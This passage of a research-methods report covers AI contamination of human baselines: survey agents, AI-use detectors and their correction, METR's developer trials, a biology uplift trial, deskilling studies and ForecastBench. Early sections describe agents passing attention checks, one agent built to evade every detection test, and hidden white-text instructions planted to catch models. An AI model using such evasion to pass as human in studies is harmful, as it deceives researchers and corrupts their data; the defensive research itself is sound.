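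Westwood ran the agent 300 times through 20 attention checks from the research literature. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and all the errors were on two of the checks. Another question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a model and hard for nearly all people, such as writing FORTRAN code or reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of them, as most people would.

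These results show that attention checks no longer separate people from software, but not how many agents are taking surveys, and Westwood acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent which completes a survey from a link has not got past a platform's defences. It would also need an account with a plausible history, and would have to avoid detection by checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot repeat the test. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

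Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's prompt, and the five tests detected every run in which the agent worked by itself. When a person helped, the tests still detected 96.7% of runs with the agent Manus but only 66.7% with OpenAI's browser Atlas, though a flaw in the survey design may have lowered both numbers. Independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests detected all of them. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, evaded every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

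The cost argument is reassuring for cheap surveys but weaker for human baselines that pay skilled participants well for several hours of work, because $6 would then be a minor expense.

In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon reports that in the company's own test, its authenticity check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true rates of missed agents and wrongly flagged people could each still be as high as about 2.4%. A bigger limitation for baselines is that the test compared AI agents with people, and a participant who reads a question and asks a chatbot on a phone differs from both.

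### How researchers detect AI use

**Text classifiers** look for patterns of wording. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) found that people could tell AI-written questionnaire answers from human ones 76% of the time, and judged the automatic detectors available at the time completely unusable. The EPFL classifier did far better because the researchers trained it for one task and had human answers from before ChatGPT. A new benchmark has no human answers from that period. A classifier trained on a researcher's own ChatGPT output may also miss text from another model, or text that a worker has edited. Text classifiers are useless when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, as in many AI benchmarks.

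**Paste and keystroke logs** record behaviour, so they still work on text that looks human. They miss anyone who photographs the screen and types the answer in by hand. In Xu and Malkin's tests, Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which paste detection caught. Anthropic's Claude agent filled in the text without any keyboard events, which researchers can also detect if they check for it. Westwood's agent typed key by key, which is harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues' best single test used typing patterns. It flagged none of the 211 people they had watched in person and 37% of MTurk participants.

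Completion time is of limited use for identifying participants who use AI. In the EPFL study on Prolific, workers who admitted using AI finished in 21.9% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), but the difference was not statistically significant.

**Hidden instructions** are sentences that people cannot see but software can read, such as white text on a white background telling a model to include a particular word. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction to use the word "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) used it in their answers. Only two of the 16 had also received a low score from reCAPTCHA, Google's automatic bot check, so the two methods caught mostly different people. Several other participants passed all the checks and then submitted identical nonsense. A hidden instruction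 works only if the model receives it along with the question, so it misses people who retype the question into a chatbot.

**Self-report** takes little effort to collect, and some people do admit using AI. In the EPFL prevention experiment, the researchers promised that honest answers would not affect pay. They also checked for two strict signs of AI use: finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, and pasting the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website adds to copied text. Of the 31 workers who showed either sign, 11 admitted using AI. Another 31 admitted it although they showed neither sign and the classifier had not flagged them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, all 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including the five whom the paste logs had flagged. When commercial agents completed the survey, Perplexity's reported AI use in 27 of 28 cases and Claude's in 34 of 35,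 though each once named ChatGPT instead of itself.

The choice of method can more than double an estimate, even for the same people. In the EPFL prevention experiment, estimated AI use among workers who faced no restrictions was 27.6% by the classifier, 15.8% by self-report and 10.9% by the two strict signs.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

If researchers know how often a detector makes mistakes, they can estimate the true share of AI users from the share it flags. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI users whom the detector flags, and specificity is the fraction of unaided participants whom it leaves alone. The flagged participants are the AI users it catches plus the unaided people it wrongly accuses:

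flagged = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for c gives

c = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of participants as chatbot users. The true share is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. The corrected figure is higher because missed chatbot users outnumber false positives. A similar adjustment by the EPFL group raised its Prolific estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

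Removing the flagged participants still leaves AI users in the baseline. In this example, out of every 100 participants, the detector correctly flags 26.7 who used AI and wrongly flags 3.3 who did not. Of the 70 who remain, 6.7 used AI, so c is still 9.5%.

When few people use AI, the estimated share of users depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If the same detector flags 8% of participants, the formula gives an estimate of 4%. With a specificity of 0.99 the estimate is 8.9%, and with 0.92 it is zero. If the flagged share is below the false-accusation rate, the estimate is negative, either by chance or because the assumed specificity is wrong.

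Zhang and colleagues also gave their tests to 211 supervised, in-person participants known to be human, and 2.4% failed. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for these false positives lowers the 6.0% failure rate on Prolific to (0.060 − 0.024) / 0.976, or 3.7%, and the 41.0% rate on MTurk to 39.5%. The Prolific rate was not statistically different from that of the in-person group. But false positives may be more common among people at home, who can look things up and paste their notes. The researchers also chose their five tests partly because these 211 people rarely failed them, which makes the tests look a little better than they would with a new group.

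Sensitivity is the larger unknown. The tests caught every fully automatic agent except the one built to beat them, but nobody has measured how often they catch a person who asks a chatbot for help with a few questions. If they caught 20% of such people, the same 6.0% failure rate would imply that about 20% of Prolific participants had used AI. Researchers therefore cannot infer much about occasional chatbot help from a low flag rate unless they have tested the detector on people who use chatbots this way.

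The same weakness affects estimates from text classifiers. The EPFL group measured its classifier's error rates on summaries that the group had generated itself. If workers rewrote ChatGPT's sentences, they would be harder to catch, and the true share would be higher than the corrected estimate.

### Asking people not to use AI, and making it harder

Three weeks after their prevalence study on Prolific, the EPFL group and its partners tested whether they could reduce AI use. They assigned 720 workers at random to nine versions of the summarisation task. Some workers received no request about AI, some received an indirect one to summarise in their own words, and some a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each of these groups, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image that they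 could not copy, and some found copying and pasting disabled. The preprint of *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each version:

| | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked for their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

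Estimated chatbot use fell by roughly half, from 27.6% to just under 16%, only when the task combined a direct instruction with an obstacle. Summaries of the experiment often quote this reduction. An instruction alone lowered the estimate by 3.6 points, and with about 80 workers in each version, the confidence intervals overlap widely. Across the whole experiment, the direct instruction and both obstacles had statistically significant effects, but the indirect request did not. Workers who knew that researchers were studying AI use were no less likely to use it.

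The direct instruction had a much larger effect on what workers admitted. With ordinary text, self-reported use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. The groups are small, but the most likely explanation is that many workers kept using AI and stopped admitting it. A researcher who bans AI and checks compliance only with a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that the ban worked.

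Xu and Malkin made a gentler request, telling Prolific participants that the study needed the real opinions of real people and asking them to agree to work without AI. Suspected use fell from 8% (four people) to zero, which could easily have been chance. The request may work better against agents. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but never completed the one with the request. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey in 21 of 30 attempts and the one with the request in 7.

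Xu and Malkin also disabled pasting for 51 MTurk participants. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, compared with 83.7% in the unrestricted survey, but they had to use a different method for this estimate because they had no paste logs. The answers did not improve. About 29% of participants gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had switched off the code that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin advise against disabling paste, partly for this reason. Disabling it also removes the best evidence of who used AI.

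Restrictions can change the human score as well as the share of AI users. The EPFL researchers measured how many of the abstract's key terms, such as the study's participants, treatment and outcomes, each summary kept. Workers told directly not to use AI kept 5.8% fewer, and the loss was similar among summaries the classifier labelled as human. The researchers suspect that these workers avoided reusing the abstract's wording in case it looked like AI. If so, the ban lowered the scores of people who obeyed it, and an AI system compared with them would look better than it should.

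Stronger methods include screen recording and the locked browsers that some universities use for exams. Xu and Malkin treat recording as a last resort because it intrudes on privacy and people can still get around it.

### Experts, and the effect on scores

None of these studies measured AI use among paid specialists, such as the doctors, programmers and virologists whose scores support claims about expert-level AI. Specialists may be less likely to use AI, since they often work under a contract and have a reputation to protect. But they may also be more tempted, because many professionals now use chatbots every day. In the EPFL experiment, workers who said they often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. An estimate of c from Prolific doesn't show which tendency is stronger among specialists.

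There is even less evidence on scores, because prevalence studies rarely measure how much AI changed users' scores. The EPFL summaries allow a rough estimate. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-made kept 40.1% of the key terms, compared with 31.2% for the rest. If 27.6% of workers used AI, the average score would be about 2.5 points higher than the unaided score. But workers chose whether to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the workers. AI-made summaries of the same abstract also overlapped more, by 45.6% on average, compared with 27.1% for human ones. This suggests that AI users may also make the same errors, which would make a crowd average less accurate.

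In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9% of the other participants, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the question correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the open questions and clicked through the rest. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so the gap may have more to do with the platform than with chatbots.

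An agent's score can be even further from what a researcher wants to measure. Westwood asked his agent to name the US state capitals while posing as people with different levels of education. It got 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who had not finished high school. The same model produced both scores, so a baseline made up of such agents would measure neither people's knowledge nor the model's ability.

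## Randomised trials that need a group without AI

An uplift trial has its own baseline, a control group that works without AI. The difference between this group's average result and that of the treated group, which has access to AI, estimates what AI adds. AI use in the control group distorts this estimate, as it distorts other baselines. Trials also need people who agree to work without AI, and by 2026 many professional programmers would not.

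### How AI use in the control group dilutes the result

Suppose people complete 50% of a set of tasks without AI and 70% with it, so the true effect of AI is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI and gain as much from it as the treated group, the controls average 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 55%. The trial then shows an effect of only 15 points. When everyone in the treated group uses AI and a share c of the control group does too,

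measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

This is the contamination formula for baselines, with the treated group in place of the AI system. Dividing the measured effect by 1 − c gives the true effect, here 15 / 0.75 = 20. If only a share u of the treated group uses the AI, the measured effect is (u − c) times the true one, so researchers divide by u − c instead.

The correction is standard in medical and economic trials, but it rests on assumptions that a trial of AI can easily break. Researchers need a good estimate of c, which is hard to get from people who have broken a rule. Group assignment must affect results only by changing who uses AI. If controls resent their assignment and stop trying, part of the measured difference comes from their lower effort, not from how useful AI is. The ban must not cause anyone to use AI who otherwise wouldn't have. Finally, AI must help everyone equally.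 Otherwise the corrected figure describes only the people whose AI use followed their assignment, and leaves out those who would have used AI in either group, who may be the people it helps most.

Controls who used AI probably differ from the rest, so removing them can bias the estimate. Suppose the rule-breakers in the example would have completed only 40% of the tasks alone, and the other controls 53.3%. Without the rule-breakers, the control group is stronger to begin with than the treated group, and the estimated effect is 16.7 points instead of 20. Many trials therefore use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their original group, whatever they did. This keeps the groups comparable, but the controls' AI use still dilutes the estimated effect.

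Dilution also makes a trial less likely to detect a real effect. Dividing the estimate by 1 − c does not fix this, because the confidence interval widens by the same factor, and an interval that included zero still does. To detect the diluted effect as reliably as the full one, a trial needs about 1/(1 − c)² times as many participants, or 1.8 times as many when c is 0.25.

### A slowdown in early 2025

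The best-known uplift trial of programmers comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

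The developers completed 246 tasks, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. METR now thinks later tools probably speed such developers up.

In the no-AI condition, developers were not allowed to use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. Developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 128 of the recordings by hand. The researchers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, or about 6%, and at least one of the three looked accidental.

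AI use in the no-AI condition would have hidden part of the slowdown by making the two conditions more alike. The researchers estimated the effect on the logarithm of completion time, so the correction applies to the logarithm. The natural logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174, and the share of no-AI recordings with AI use was 0.056, so the corrected effect is 0.174 / (1 − 0.056) = 0.184, a slowdown of 20%. With only 54 recordings, the true share could be as high as about 15%, which would make the slowdown 23%. Developers also prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the recordings where AI was allowed. Correcting for both shares gives 0.174 / (0.836 − 0.056) = 0.223, a slowdown of 25%. That is probably too high, because the 16.4% includes recordings where developers may have used autocomplete, as they did on most AI-allowed tasks.

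Screen recording may have changed how people worked. Domenic Denicola, who maintains the web-browser engine jsdom, took part in the trial and described it on his website, domenic.me. He worked on nine tasks with AI and ten without, and felt that he was always "on" because someone was watching. He recalled the no-AI tasks as coding without distractions on a codebase he knew well. If others felt the same, they finished the no-AI tasks faster than they would in ordinary unaided work. The recordings covered both conditions, but being watched cannot shorten the time a developer spends waiting for an AI system or correcting its output.

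The trial randomised tasks, so every developer worked in both conditions. This removed differences in skill between the groups, but each participant had to give up AI for about half of the work. Becker and colleagues warned that developers who rely heavily on AI might refuse to take part for that reason. Nobody raised this objection during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it made them unlikely to join another such study. Unfinished work was not yet a problem, as three developers left seven no-AI tasks undone, four left six AI-allowed tasks undone, and those who finished everything still showed a 21% slowdown.

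### Developers who would not give up AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it on 24 February 2026 (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, to work on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

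| Developers | Number | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance alone could explain either apparent speedup. The returning developers' change from a slowdown to a speedup suggests that AI tools improved, but the ten who came back were those still willing to work without AI for a third of the original pay.

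METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

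Some developers also left tasks unfinished after the coin flip assigned those tasks to the no-AI condition, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. These losses are more damaging than tasks that nobody submitted, because they happen after randomisation and only in one group. If developers abandon the longest no-AI tasks, work without AI seems faster than it was, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

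METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected the most from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and that AI would have halved the time on those and cut it by 4% on the rest. The average saving per task would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2%, but the trial would measure only 4%. METR did not report the share of tasks withheld. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks.

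The argument assumes that AI helps more where developers expect it to, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong on average. A re-analysis of the second trial by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This is some evidence for METR's view of the direction of the bias, but it suggests that the correction is small. If the withheld tasks also gained 12%, adding them back as a fifth of the total would raise the overall speedup only from 6% to about 7%. For the true speedup to be much larger, the withheld tasks must have gained far more than the submitted tasks that developers expected AI to speed up most. That is possible, since developers presumably withheld the tasks they most dreaded doing by hand.

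The lower bound also accounts only for bias from missing people and tasks, so chance could still have made the estimates too high. Some developers worked with several AI agents at once, or did an unrelated task while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. AI looks slower than it is if they counted the agent's running time as their own, and faster than it is if they left out time spent checking on several agents. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions, in which case the times are not for the same work.

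METR repeated its trial with more than three times as many developers and published the data, but developers' refusals to participate made the result hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) overstated the problem by reporting that these refusals had prevented METR from repeating the study.

### Replacing the control group

Stricter supervision can reduce AI use among controls, but it may drive away more of the people who depend on AI. METR's proposed redesigns involve similar trade-offs. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. Another option is to give every developer the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can withhold the ones they would hate to do without AI. The first trial deliberately avoided this design because artificial tasks are often unlike a developer's real work.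 METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it. But METR expects this to drive away more developers, and comparing different people requires a larger sample to detect the same effect.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions methods that don't use a control group, such as automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. The transcripts show what developers do with AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

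In May 2026, METR (2026) also published a survey of technical workers, 349 of them according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On several measures of the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. When respondents were asked the same question about different dates, their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

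Working three times as fast means finishing in a third of the time, a saving of 67%. The second trial's estimated time savings of 18% and 4% correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. The survey and the trial covered different people, and the trial probably misses some of the largest gains, but a gap this wide also raises doubts about the survey. Its respondents had to guess how fast they would have worked without AI. The developers in the first trial made the same kind of guess after doing tasks both ways, and got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

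METR found the answers broadly consistent and judged only 3% of respondents anomalous enough to remove. This consistency is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, because people who share a mistaken impression will also agree. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the change in value than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

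### A trial that kept AI out

A control group without AI is easier to maintain when the participants are beginners and the researchers control the workplace. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial matters for biosecurity because chatbots might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

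The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three practical tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The language-model group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

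The control group worked on computers and phones supplied by the study, in a separate space from the other group. Firewalls on the network and devices blocked all the language-model tools the researchers knew of, including AI companies' websites and AI summaries in search engines. Controls could not use email or messaging apps. They could read online forums but not post questions, which kept them from getting a chatbot's answer through another person. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites participants used.

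The participants went home after each four-hour session, where the firewalls no longer applied. The rules forbade studying for the tasks outside the sessions and forbade controls to use language models for help, but the researchers relied on a questionnaire to check compliance. Of the 76 controls, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer.

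People tend to under-report AI use that breaks a rule. In the crowd-work experiment on Prolific, a ban reduced admitted AI use far more than estimated use. But contamination cannot explain the biology result. If all seven who gave no answer had used AI, c would be 11 / 76, or 14.5%. The controls did slightly better than the treated group, and the correction would widen that gap from 1.4 points to 1.6. The confidence interval for the effect of language models ran from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, and the correction raises the upper end to about 8.

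Low success rates were a much bigger problem. Hong and colleagues had planned on 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI use in the treated group also varied widely, from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) over the eight weeks. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving these novices access to chatbots, and more skilful users might have gained more.

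Refusals did not unbalance this trial as they did METR's. Twelve controls and thirteen people in the language-model group left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted all of them as not having completed the sequence. Controls became more convinced over time that a language model would have helped them, but they reported similar effort and frustration to the other group, so there is little sign that resentment made them give up. Participants were also new to laboratory work and not used to doing it with AI, and anyone who refused random assignment could not join. Experienced biologists who already use chatbots every day might be much harder to recruit.

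### AI summaries in search results

In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues let developers in the no-AI condition use search engines, while noting that search engines sometimes use AI. A developer who read an AI summary above the search results therefore broke no rule, and the researchers presumably would not have counted this among the three violations. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, so their control group came closer to a search-only baseline.

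AI summaries in search results can give every control a little help, whereas rule-breaking gives a few controls a lot. If summaries gave each control a tenth of the benefit of a chatbot, the measured effect would shrink by 10%, just as it would if one control in ten used a chatbot freely. But a questionnaire about chatbots would probably miss this help, because people who read a summary while searching may not think of themselves as having used AI.

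Whether to block AI search summaries depends on what the researchers want to compare. If they block the summaries, the trial measures what language models add to an internet without AI answers. This comparison is cleaner, but most people no longer use that internet. If they leave the summaries in, the trial measures what a chatbot adds to ordinary searching today, and that benefit will shrink as search engines improve, even if the chatbot stays the same. Blocking is also never complete, because a firewall that stops the summaries still lets through articles written with a chatbot and posted on ordinary websites.

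### People who do worse once AI is gone

Contamination and refusal usually make AI look less useful than it is. Past reliance on AI makes it look more useful than it is, because controls who have lost some of their unaided skill score too low. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility after finding a speedup for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. They warned that such a gain could come from weaker work without AI rather than better work with it. A second developer later corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours, and the two developers together showed no speedup.

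The most widely discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

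Doctors who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial confined to those three months would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI, but the AI-assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own rate before the AI was introduced.

The comparison over time was not randomised, and critics offered other explanations for the drop in unaided detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that examinations rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, so doctors may have missed growths because they were busier. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study therefore does not establish how much of the drop was due to lost skill.

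Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, but over much shorter periods. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group did not finish the programming significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a later quiz without AI, compared with 67% for the others. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had practised with AI solved fewer problems once they had to work without it, though uneven exclusion of participants across the groups may explain part of the gap. *Tool and Trainer?* found instead that training with AI improved later unaided diagnosis.

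These experiments tested people soon after they had learned or practised something with AI, so they show whether AI gets in the way of learning, not whether experts lose skills they already have. A programmer with ten years' experience might lose speed after a year of delegating her coding to AI and recover it within a week. To measure such losses, researchers would have to randomise experienced people to months of work with or without AI, and test everyone unaided before and after. The group without AI would have to work that way for months, when many of METR's developers would not do so for even half of their tasks.

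## Forecasting: AI systems against superforecasters and crowds

Forecasting researchers face the same problem METR had with programmers, which is that the people whose skill they want to measure increasingly work with AI. One leading benchmark compares AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, while a series of tournaments has professional forecasters compete against current AI systems. In both, the best systems now score roughly level with expert forecasters, but the benchmark's human score is old, and the tournament forecasters may have used AI.

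The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### The human round of 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up entirely of questions about future events, so no model can have memorised the answers. Its market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. Its dataset questions come from statistical series; one example is whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a given date than it is now. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two kinds of question.

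In July 2024 the researchers put 200 of these questions to two groups. They recruited 500 members of the public through Prolific and Facebook advertisements and gave each a one-hour survey of 20 random questions, asking for probabilities and reasons. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, who had nine days to answer at least 20 questions each. About halfway through, the superforecasters could begin seeing and discussing one another's forecasts. On average, each question received 49 answers from the public and eight from the superforecasters. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

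| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Copying the market, and answering 50% on dataset questions | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

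Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model at the time. It tied with the public and was clearly worse than the superforecasters.

The paper describes the survey instructions without mentioning any rule on AI use. Participants read a consent form, and before each question they were told to predict the probability that the answer was yes. The researchers excluded some members of the public who answered a preliminary survey suspiciously fast or shared an IP address with many others. These checks can catch careless people and those with several accounts, but not someone who asks a chatbot about each question. The superforecasters skipped the preliminary survey.

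AI use probably did little to improve the superforecasters' score. The best model scored 0.136 without the market's forecast, much worse than their 0.096, so pasting in a chatbot's answers would usually have made a superforecaster less accurate. Using a chatbot to find news might have helped a little. The superforecaster data include optional fields for search terms and web pages consulted, so a researcher could check these for chatbot addresses, but only for participants who listed them.

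It is harder to tell for the public. Answering twenty questions with written reasons in an hour is the kind of tedious work that led about a third of Prolific workers to use ChatGPT in 2023. Karger and colleagues report only the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so the published scores do not show whether a chatbot would have helped a typical participant. If many participants did use one, the tie between the public and the best model is partly a comparison of AI with AI.

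### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Another 17 submissions were ahead of superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

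The institute calls the leading systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A small or noisy comparison can produce a high p-value even when two forecasters differ in accuracy, so the claim of parity depends on how small a gap the benchmark can detect.

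The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the results could change as more questions resolve and that the confidence intervals of many submissions overlap substantially. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

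Overlapping intervals matter more now than they did in 2024. In the 2024 round, the superforecasters' interval (0.076 to 0.116) also overlapped the best model's (0.099 to 0.146), but Karger and colleagues still found a clear difference (p < 0.001) because the people and the model had answered the same questions. A hard question worsened both scores, so its effect largely cancelled out in the comparison. The 2026 systems answered questions that superforecasters never saw, so comparing them with superforecasters lacks this advantage.

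ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare new systems with superforecasters who answered earlier questions, but this adjustment can mislead. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a reference model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.18 on a 2026 set, where lower scores are better. The newer questions look harder by 0.03, so the superforecasters' 0.096 on the 2024 questions becomes an estimated 0.126 on the 2026 set, and a new system that scores 0.12 appears to beat them. But the harder questions might have worsened the superforecasters' score by only 0.01, to 0.106, which would put the new system behind them. Only new human forecasts could show which estimate is right.

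Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that improving AI systems are being compared with a single snapshot of human performance from July 2024. It also objects that the people worked "largely alone" and had little chance to update, whereas its superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The complaint about working alone is overstated, since the 2024 round had a group stage. The complaint about updating is fairer, because the score came from one set of forecasts with a single due date.

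The company also thinks that the questions are too easy to answer from data. It points out that two of the institute's examples of market questions, on World Cup goals and on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be settled from sports databases and climate records. A win on ForecastBench is therefore limited evidence of skill at forecasting wars or elections, but this does not make the comparison unfair on the questions it covers.

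Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the parity claim. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But several superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. One noted that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. If ten slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The real figure would be lower, because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together.

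### Market prices as a human reference

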